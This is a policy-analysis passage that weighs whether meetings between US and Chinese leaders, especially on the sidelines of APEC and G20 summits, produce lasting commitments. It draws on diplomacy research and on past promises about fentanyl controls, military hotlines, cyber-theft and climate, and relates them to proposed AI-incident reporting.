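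*Face-to-face diplomacy* (Holmes, 2018) combines neuroscience with historical cases, including Ronald Reagan's meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. *Does UNGA Matter* (Patel, 2023), a review of research prompted by the annual UN General Assembly, describes some of the laboratory work, including an experiment in which researchers scanned pairs of people in conversation. Their brain activity synchronised when they talked face to face, but not when they could only hear each other. The experiment was very different from a summit such as Biden and Xi's, where two practised politicians spoke through interpreters with advisers beside them.

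Research on whether business negotiations go better in person is mixed. According to Patel, an experiment with 80 students found no significant difference in results between bargaining in person and electronically. But a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, found more hostility and lower profits in virtual negotiations.

The historical evidence has its own weaknesses. de Posch (2018), reviewing Holmes's book, noted that most sources on diplomacy are insiders' personal reflections, from which it is hard to generalise. *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, from William & Mary, where Holmes teaches, lists the further objections that leaders lie and change their minds, and that governments change. Neville Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler, which the University of Birmingham described as a key case study for the book, illustrate the danger. Chamberlain came home from Munich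 in 1938 believing he had secured peace, and Hitler broke the agreement within months.

If Holmes is right, meetings between leaders should help most with promises that nobody can verify, such as the Lima statement. They would help less with AI accidents, because a president may judge correctly that his counterpart means no harm and still learn nothing about whether a company in that country can control its software.

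### Trading across subjects

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as a "two-level game". A leader negotiates with other governments at one level and with ministries, parties and interest groups at home at the other. Each side has a "win-set", the range of deals its domestic groups would accept, and an agreement has to fall within both win-sets.

Ministries negotiating separately can easily miss a deal that trades concessions across subjects. The group with the greatest interest in a subject usually takes the most extreme position on it. Putnam gives the example of the Law of the Sea talks, where the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If every department sets the position on its own subject, other governments will almost certainly reject the combined package. A leader can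 give way on one subject to gain on another.

Suppose Washington wants Chinese companies to report dangerous AI accidents within a day, and Beijing wants lower tariffs on consumer goods. China's internet regulator would refuse because it would have to admit to the accidents and would gain nothing from the tariff cut. American trade officials would also refuse, since the reports would give them nothing in return for the tariffs. Only someone responsible for both subjects can judge whether the exchange is worth making.

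Putnam's main case is the 1978 Bonn summit, where the leaders of seven large market economies agreed on a package of promises. West Germany promised extra spending or tax cuts worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam argues that the deal was possible because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed" into it.

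Putnam builds his theory from examples like the Bonn summit and does not test it statistically. The governments at Bonn were also allies, and he could reconstruct their internal arguments. Outsiders know far less about which Chinese officials might welcome American pressure on AI safety.

He also argues that a divided government can sometimes make deals more easily. Suppose 45% of the people whose approval matters would accept deal A but not B, 45% would accept B but not A, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each deal then has 55% support. If 90% would accept only A, a leader could not get B approved. By this logic, the quarrel in Trump's cabinet over chip controls should have widened the range of possible agreements. Guo thought it had instead left Chinese officials unsure whom to talk to. Both can be true, because a divided government has more options only if someone can choose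 between them. This is a reason to negotiate with the president himself.

A leader who can trade concessions across subjects can also retaliate across them, so disputes over other issues could disrupt cooperation on AI safety. Beijing suspended arms-control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, Xinhua placed Xi's sentence on AI directly before his warning that Washington should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, though that order is not itself a threat. Safety measures agreed in exchange for tariff cuts may end when the trade deal does. An incident channel could then close when relations are bad, which is when the two governments most need to warn each other.

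### Deadlines and the demand for announcements

A summit date forces ministries that could otherwise argue indefinitely to produce something by a deadline. In *Summit Meetings*, a study of American leaders' meetings with their Soviet and Russian counterparts, Druckman and Wallensteen (2017) borrow the term "action-forcing events" for this effect. They think summits may push officials to speed up negotiations already under way.

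Presidents also want something to announce. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" in Shenzhen after the midterm elections. *Cold War Tango*, which uses a new dataset of US–Soviet summits, finds that leaders then had similar motives, and that tenure and job security did more to explain their desire for a meeting than strategic or economic concerns did. Because the study examines why leaders sought summits, it is not evidence that the summits produced useful agreements.

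The same pressure can make an agreement worse. Imagine that three days before a summit, American officials want each side to report any AI break-in within an hour, while Chinese officials want to report only break-ins that cause deaths, and to have a week to do so. They can compromise, drop the subject, or write that both sides will "strengthen communication on AI incidents". A compromise needs more time and approval from several ministries. Dropping the subject leaves the presidents with less to announce. The vague sentence avoids both problems, but its vagueness becomes obvious only when someone tries to apply it.

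At Woodside, the presidents promised "government talks" without settling what the talks would cover. In Shenzhen, the two sides agreed to "map out an action plan" but left its contents for later. Deadlines favour subjects that are nearly ready, so an easy subject can displace a hard but important one.

State visits also create deadlines, but the two governments can reschedule a visit, while APEC and the G20 go ahead whether or not a bilateral text is ready. A fixed date puts more pressure on officials, but it also means they can't take another month to finish good work.

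### What the summit occasion adds

Visiting a rival's capital can be politically awkward. Druckman and Wallensteen note that people may see a leader who accepts an invitation as bowing to the other side, although supporters may call the trip brave. Governments have often avoided this problem by meeting somewhere neutral, such as Geneva or Reykjavik. A multilateral summit is another way to avoid it, since neither leader has to ask for the trip.

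The advantage is smaller when one of the two countries hosts the summit. Trump had to fly to China for APEC in 2026, whereas the meetings in Lima and Busan didn't require either country's president to visit the other country.

Some observers also think leaders talk better on the margins of a summit. GZERO Media's *Three Key UNGA Meetings We Won't See* argues that leaders who cross paths at the United Nations can talk more freely than at formal summits, which involve protocol and political pitfalls. Tristen Naylor of the London School of Economics, quoted by Patel, believes the most effective diplomacy happens "on the margins" and in the corridors. AP's *Behind group photos, 'bilats' are where much talking occurs*, written before the 2017 APEC summit, suggests that most real progress probably happens outside the group sessions.

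These are experienced observers' judgements, not measurements of results. They also describe encounters less formal than a meeting between Xi and an American president, who sit across a table with ministers beside them and an agenda that officials have prepared. Such a meeting is nearly as formal as a state visit but much shorter.

If interpreters repeat each remark after the speaker finishes, each president gets about 15 minutes to talk in an hour-long meeting. Simultaneous interpretation, which the presidents used at Woodside, roughly doubles that. They have to fit AI into that time along with trade, Taiwan and any current crisis.

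The leaders also have meetings with other leaders. Wang counted 28 bilateral meetings in three days around the G20 summit where Biden and Xi first met as presidents (*Bilateral Meetings at Bali*, 2022). In Shenzhen, Xi held a series of meetings with other leaders before Trump arrived. On the day of his bilateral meeting with Trump, Xi also hosted the APEC leaders and held a summit with Trump and Putin, the first face-to-face meeting of the three countries' leaders, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China-Russia-U.S. Shenzhen Summit of groundbreaking significance* (2026).

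Sideline meetings are so common that many can take place without anyone expecting a commitment. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, counted 49 at regional summits in the Biden administration's first 18 months. A yearly summit does not guarantee a meeting either, since each country's leader has skipped a G20 summit in recent years.

### What statistical studies have found

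Druckman and Wallensteen collected just over 100 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. They compared the number of meetings each year with the number of wars each country was fighting before, during and after that year, and with the number of resolutions the UN Security Council passed. After the Cold War, leaders met more often in years when their countries were involved in more wars, but the meetings did not reduce the fighting. Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that summits mostly reflect the state of relations and rarely change it.

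Their study comes closest to separating sideline meetings from other kinds. It classifies 39 meetings as bilateral and 65 as multilateral, and after the Cold War most of the multilateral ones took place around the UN, the G8, the G20 or APEC. Multilateral meetings were more frequent when the United States was at war (a correlation of about 0.6), but their frequency was almost unrelated to Russian wars. The study suggests that American presidents may have wanted allies around them in wartime.

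This finding is about when leaders meet and does not show which format produces better agreements. "Multilateral" is also broader than "sideline", because it includes any meeting at which other countries' leaders were present, so the three-way summit in Shenzhen would count. The study gives a ten-minute encounter in 2014 the same weight as three days in Tehran in 1943. Its main outcome is war, so it would not count a promise to hold talks or open a channel. It has no Chinese data, though the authors name China as a useful case for later research.

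Studies of leaders' visits are more encouraging. Patel summarises several:

| What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| 13,207 visits to and from France, 1977–2007 | French exports about 8% higher when a French official had visited |
| Chinese leaders' visits and China's trade with 184 countries, 1998–2014 | More trade in the two to three years after a visit |
| Polls before and after 86 high-level visits | Approval of the visiting leader up 2.3 percentage points |
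| 53 years of US presidential visits | Leaders who met the president were more likely to stay in office |

These results do not transfer easily to AI. Leaders choose where to travel, and they may favour countries where trade is about to grow anyway or where the host looks secure. Companies can respond to a friendly visit by signing contracts, but a nuclear command or an AI regulator needs precise instructions. Most of the visits were also to a single country, as state visits are. Patel concludes that the effects of face-to-face diplomacy "are not huge".

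None of these studies isolates the commitments that two leaders make when they meet on the sidelines of a larger summit. The University of Denver has catalogued every known foreign trip by the leaders of more than 200 countries from 1990 to 2024, which may help. But to compare sideline meetings with state visits, researchers would also have to record what the leaders promised on each trip and how difficult the subject was.

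### Leaders authorise, officials do the detailed work

The evidence fits a division of labour in which presidents decide what their governments will attempt, and officials and experts work out how. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev spent most of their time without advisers. According to Druckman and Wallensteen, Reagan made an "outrageous" proposal on missiles, Gorbachev accepted it in principle, and Reagan then came under pressure to retract or modify it. The summit ended without an agreement. Officials from the defence and foreign ministries and the intelligence services then took over, and a year later the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating short- and medium-range missiles. Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that summits are poorly suited to negotiating details but can occasionally change the direction of a relationship.

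Officials can do their work before or after the leaders give their approval. In Lima the presidents approved a sentence that officials had already negotiated. At Woodside they approved talks that officials then had to design. The leaders' approval was of little use there because the American delegation reached Geneva without permission to negotiate over export controls, the hardest question.

Engineers and officials can write the rules for sending and answering alerts on the incident channel, but they cannot promise that the channel will stay open after the next arms sale to Taiwan, or that a government will not treat a warning as an admission of guilt. Only the presidents can credibly make those promises, and they could do so in two sentences at a sideline meeting.

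One objection is that presidential approval can replace the detailed work. CNA reported that Yang questioned how much officials had settled about the rules of the new Board of Trade, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit described the purpose of the Shenzhen meeting as "Let's just keep talking". Officials may also put off decisions they could make themselves because another summit is coming.

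Another objection is that officials who disagree with a promise can obstruct it. Putnam's account of Bonn gives some reason for optimism. Jimmy Carter's closest political aides opposed freeing oil prices even after he had promised to do so, and Congress had blocked the policy for years. But officials who favoured it could now cite his promise, which was central to the administration's internal debate that winter. In April 1979 Carter ordered that prices be freed gradually, though his aides had the final step delayed until after the next election.

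A promise on AI would probably work the same way, and help most where officials in both capitals already want to carry it out. In Washington, Bessent has argued for the incident channel, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone of similar rank is doing the same in Beijing.

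## Have earlier promises from US–China leaders' meetings been kept?

The AI promises are too few and too recent to show how well such promises last, but American and Chinese presidents' promises on other subjects go back much further. China placed a whole class of fentanyl drugs under legal control within five months of promising to do so. The military channels that the presidents agreed to restore in 2023 reopened, but Beijing was refusing some contacts again a year later. The actions each promise required explain these differences better than where the presidents met.

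### Fentanyl after the Buenos Aires G20

After Trump and Xi had a working dinner during the G20 summit in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, each government issued its own statement on fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. The two statements differed slightly, according to Euronews (2018). The White House said Xi had agreed to "designate Fentanyl as a Controlled Substance". The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in WPTV's *China agrees to make fentanyl a controlled substance*, said China had decided to control "the entire category of fentanyl-type substances" and would start revising its laws.

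The Chinese wording contained the important part of the promise, which was to control fentanyl drugs as a whole class. China already controlled 25 variants of fentanyl, but manufacturers could change a few atoms in the molecule and export a drug that was not on the list. When China announced in April 2019 that it would list the whole class, an official of its narcotics commission said this would "completely block the loopholes", according to Medical Xpress (2019). The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2021) records that China said it had acted partly "to respond to the U.S. side's concern".

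Direct shipments of fentanyl from China to the United States almost stopped after the 2019 controls. In 2016 and 2017, China was the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from shipments entering the United States. In March 2025, the State Department reported that it had detected almost none arriving directly from China since the controls. Both findings appear in the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

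Collins (2018) had dismissed the Buenos Aires announcement as a political "sugar rush" that distracted from the response to overdoses at home. He was wrong if he meant that nothing would come of it, but right that it would not solve the American problem. Traffickers switched to precursors, the chemicals that others use to make fentanyl. They had already responded to China's February 2018 controls on two precursors by sending Mexico a different one that was still legal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Greenwood and Fashola (2021), in *Illicit Fentanyl from China*, found that traffickers also moved some manufacturing to India and sent precursors through third countries.

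American deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 77,695 in the year to June 2023, four years after China kept its promise. They fell to about 37,400 in 2025, but Chinese controls are only one possible cause, according to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Others include treatment, changes in the cartels and wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

### Counternarcotics after Woodside and Busan

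At Woodside in 2023, Biden and Xi set up a working group on counternarcotics. By their meeting in Lima a year later, China had placed controls on 55 more synthetic drugs and precursors and closed some of the companies and online platforms that supplied them, according to the White House.

This cooperation then became part of the tariff dispute. In February 2025 Trump ordered an extra 10% tariff on Chinese goods, arguing that Beijing was failing to stop suppliers of fentanyl ingredients. Beijing said such tariffs "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation against drugs. That June it still finished placing controls on all the fentanyl precursors on the United Nations list, as a UN convention already required.

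After the Busan meeting in October 2025, the White House reported that China had agreed to stop shipping certain chemicals to North America. China introduced export controls on 13 precursor chemicals in November. The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* reported that it added three more in May 2026, just after Trump's visit to Beijing, and that exporters now need a special licence to send them to the United States, Mexico or Canada. China added two more around Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to CBS News.

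The two countries' police also work on cases together. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) describes an investigation with the FBI in which Chinese police arrested 21 suspects that August. In Global Times' *Chinese authorities solve multiple drug cases based on US-provided intelligence* (2026), a Chinese official lists other joint work, including the return of fugitives. Both are Chinese accounts of China's own efforts, and the State Department called China's enforcement "uneven and opaque" in its 2025 report. It is also unclear what became of the Woodside working group. Xinhua does not mention it, and credits an intelligence exchange the two countries set up in 2002.

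### Bali and the balloon

Beijing cut off military contacts with Washington in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When Biden and Xi met at the G20 in Bali that November, they agreed that senior officials would keep in touch on subjects such as climate change and debt, and that Antony Blinken would go to China to follow up.

In early February 2023, Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing just before he was due to leave because a Chinese surveillance balloon had appeared over the United States. US forces shot the balloon down on 4 February. The Pentagon said it asked for a call between the two defence chiefs straight afterwards and China declined. Blinken made the trip in June.

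The governments eventually did what the presidents had agreed in Bali. But the agreement failed when contact between senior officials would have been most useful, and the presidents had not restored the military channels that could have carried the call.

### Military channels since Woodside

At Woodside the presidents agreed to restore three kinds of military contact. Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and maritime safety talks in April. Calls between theatre commanders, who run each side's forces in a region, began in September; in mid-2024 the Department of Defense had still expected them "in the coming months". These dates come from the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress under the department's new name. Some of the talks had been dormant since 2020 or earlier,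 so the quarrel over Pelosi's visit was not the only reason they had stopped.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep these military channels open. That month, China's military refused a meeting with the US defence secretary, and in late 2024 it ignored a request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a call. The talks on safety at sea still went ahead. Cancelling technical talks sends less of a political message than refusing a prominent meeting, and mainly makes accidents more likely.

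Military contacts increased under Trump. The two defence ministers met in Malaysia in late 2025 and agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, The Watch reported. That December, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, held the 19th round of defence policy talks in Washington, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Officers met to discuss safety at sea in May 2026 in Honolulu and from 18 to 20 November in Shanghai. The Shanghai talks started two days after Washington tightened its chip controls.

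A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the group's first meeting, but the Chinese defence ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), says it was the fourth. The Chinese figure is more plausible because the Pentagon's own report lists a second meeting in October 2024.

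The group's work may lead to a new document. After Xi's visit in September, China announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. United Daily News reported that the White House left this out of its list of results, and no signing is known as of 4 December. The newspaper also listed two 2014 memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and one on how ships should behave when they meet, with a 2015 annex on aircraft. The officers in Shanghai reviewed how the two sides had followed the rules on encounters over the past year, so those rules are still in use after more than a decade in which political channels opened and closed.

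### Does Beijing sell the return of contacts?

Isaac Kardon explained the on-and-off pattern in his part of Huang and colleagues' commentary on Woodside. He argued that Beijing withholds defence contacts to show displeasure at other US actions, then offers to resume them as a "concession" and uses this to bargain for its other aims. On this view, Biden received something at Woodside that the two countries had already had in 2022.

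The tactic works only if Washington wants the contacts more than Beijing does, which is probably the case. American ships and aircraft operate close to the Chinese coast, and a reliable telephone line makes that safer. Chinese commanders would prefer the ships and aircraft to stay away, so they have less reason to reduce the risk.

Kardon's claim that Beijing suspends contacts as a punishment has good support. China cut contacts over Pelosi's trip and refused meetings again in 2024, and the Pentagon also concluded that Beijing treats contacts as a way "to punish or reward". The Pentagon is a party to the dispute, but the dates of these events do not depend on its judgement. The claim that Beijing trades the return of contacts for concessions is harder to support, because Kardon does not identify anything that Biden gave up for it at Woodside. China may have resumed talks because relations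 had improved. The Pentagon also reports that Beijing kept seeking working-level contacts in 2024 to judge American intentions and influence American behaviour.

Washington's actions may also explain the recovery. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst quoted by Robson (2026), thought Washington had shown its resolve by accepting the costs of a trade war and was then able to offer better military relations. This is difficult to test because the trade truce calmed the whole relationship at about the same time.

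Open channels may go unused in an emergency. Kardon called it "a heroic assumption" that the Chinese military would pick up the telephone in a crisis. UA.News reported that contacts through the hotline remained limited after the two countries agreed to reopen it in 2023. In July 2026, Smith said that Washington wanted communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics" (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). Robson reported that the Chinese ambassador, speaking at the same event, named four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge, including Taiwan and China's right to development. The channels have not yet faced a dispute as serious as the one in 2022.

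### The 2015 promise on cyber-theft

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. They did not rule out spying for political or military purposes.

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. The company examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 affected networks in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune,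 reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

FireEye was more cautious, because the decline had begun more than a year before the agreement. It pointed to Xi's reforms, which brought military hacking units under central control, and to his campaign against officials who used state resources for private gain. American pressure had also grown. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the press reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. MIT Technology Review reported that some of Obama's officials credited this pressure.

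The monthly figures are consistent with the agreement having had some effect. Break-ins fell by about 43% in the 15 months before July 2015, which was nearly half of the total fall, and then more steeply, by almost 90% in the next ten months. FireEye noticed a dip just before the visit and suggested that Beijing may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. The threat of sanctions and the promise came too close together for the figures to separate their effects, and Xi may well have made the promise to avoid the sanctions.

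FireEye's figures also cover only the break-ins the company could see, mostly on its customers' networks. They include break-ins for any purpose, while the presidents' promise covered only commercial theft. A hacker who copies navigation software, for example, could be working for an aircraft manufacturer or for the air force. Lawfare questioned how far commercial theft had fallen, since FireEye's study lists recent break-ins at semiconductor and other technology companies.

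The improvement does not seem to have lasted. The White House statement from Buenos Aires in December 2018 lists "cyber intrusions and cyber theft" among the problems the two countries still had to negotiate. Later that month, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign against companies, and American officials accused Beijing of breaking the 2015 promise, which Beijing denied. By the American account, the promise held for three years at most. The 2015 agreement did not cover the Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure that Biden raised in Lima.

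### The climate announcement of 2014

Obama went to Beijing for the APEC summit in November 2014 and stayed on for a state visit. On 12 November, he and Xi issued a joint announcement on climate change with a target for each country. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising around 2030, and by then the country would get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources.

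The announcement helped lead to the Paris Agreement a year later. Trump then withdrew the United States from that agreement, Biden rejoined it, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. Independent estimates put US emissions in 2024 at about a fifth below their 2005 level, well short of the 2025 target. China's deadline has not arrived, though it was already close to its 20% energy target in 2024. Outsiders could measure the American shortfall because the announcement's text was precise and public, but the text did not bind Obama's successor.

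### What the kept promises have in common

| Promise | Occasion | Who had to act | Can outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate targets, 2014 | State visit and APEC | Both, for over a decade | Yes | US well behind in 2024, China's deadline still ahead |
| No commercial cyber-theft, 2015 | State visit | Both, by holding back | Partly | Break-ins fell, but Washington alleged a breach in 2018 |
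| Control of all fentanyl drugs, 2018 | G20 | China | Yes | Announced within five months |
| Contact between senior officials, 2022 | G20 | Both | Yes | Main visit four months late |
| Work against drugs, 2023 | APEC | Both | Partly | Continued despite the tariff dispute |
| Military channels, 2023 | APEC | Both | Yes | Reopened in 2024, with refusals late that year |
| Export controls on precursors, 2025 | APEC | China | Yes | 13 chemicals the next month |

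The two promises most clearly kept both required China to issue a rule. Chinese ministries could do this without waiting for the United States, and anyone could read the rules. A promise to keep talking, however, has to be kept month after month, and either side can break it by not responding.

It also helps if a particular agency is responsible for keeping the promise. China's drug regulators could add chemicals to lists they already maintained. In *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, Pan describes an older example that did not depend on a single summit. From the 1980s, China accepted controls on nuclear exports in return for access to American nuclear technology, and American specialists helped train the officials who would run the controls. In 1996, after a Chinese state company had sold equipment to Pakistan without permission, Washington made stricter controls a condition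 of further trade. The United States heavily restricted nuclear trade with China in 2018, but China still has the control system and now uses it to threaten limits on rare earth exports.

However, even promises that are specific and easy to check are not always kept. The White House put a yearly figure on the farm purchases that China promised during the Beijing visit, and anyone can count the shipments. By November 2026, China was on track to meet its separate pledge on soybeans but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised to buy, bdnews24.com reported. Beijing controls much of this buying and may be holding purchases back to use in later negotiations, much as Kardon believes it does with military contacts.

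Continuing interest is therefore probably the most important condition, but also the hardest to identify in advance. Lost interest doesn't explain a broken promise if the broken promise is the only evidence for it. A better sign is whether a government keeps acting on a promise when relations are bad. China went on controlling precursors during the 2025 tariff dispute, which suggests that it saw some benefit to itself, or at least little harm, in doing so.

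The Lima statement on nuclear weapons most resembles the cyber promise, since both require governments to limit what they do in secret. Compliance with the Lima statement is even harder to check, because no outside company can count violations as FireEye counted break-ins. The AI incident channel is more like the military hotlines.

### Does the venue explain the difference?

The two quickest results in the table came from sideline meetings, at the G20 and APEC, while the promises on climate and cyber-theft, both made on visits, ran into trouble. The difference may not be due to the venue, because the promises made on visits were also harder to keep. Cutting a country's emissions takes many years, under several governments, whereas adding a class of drugs to a list took China a few months.

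China's controls on precursor chemicals allow a fairer comparison because China took the same kind of action after different kinds of meeting. It restricted exports of 13 chemicals after a sideline meeting and of five more around two state visits. The smaller numbers in 2026 do not necessarily mean that state visits work less well, since officials may have dealt with the most important chemicals first.

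Trump and Xi made very different kinds of promises at their Buenos Aires dinner. China agreed to buy a "not yet agreed upon, but very substantial" amount of American goods, and the two sides agreed to try to settle their disputes over technology and trade within 90 days. They missed that deadline, and in May 2019 Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to 25%. China kept its promise on fentanyl, which it made at the same dinner. When promises of the same kind are compared, these cases give little sign that the venue mattered, although there are too few to detect a small effect.

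These cases are also not a representative sample. People still write about the fentanyl and cyber promises because something happened afterwards, while other promises fail without anyone recording it. This comparison includes only two of the many results Wang Yi listed from Woodside. The promises also can't be compared evenly, because the cyber agreement is 11 years old and the Busan promise on export controls is only one. To find a success rate, researchers would have to list every promise in both governments' accounts of every meeting and check each one after the same interval, such as two years.
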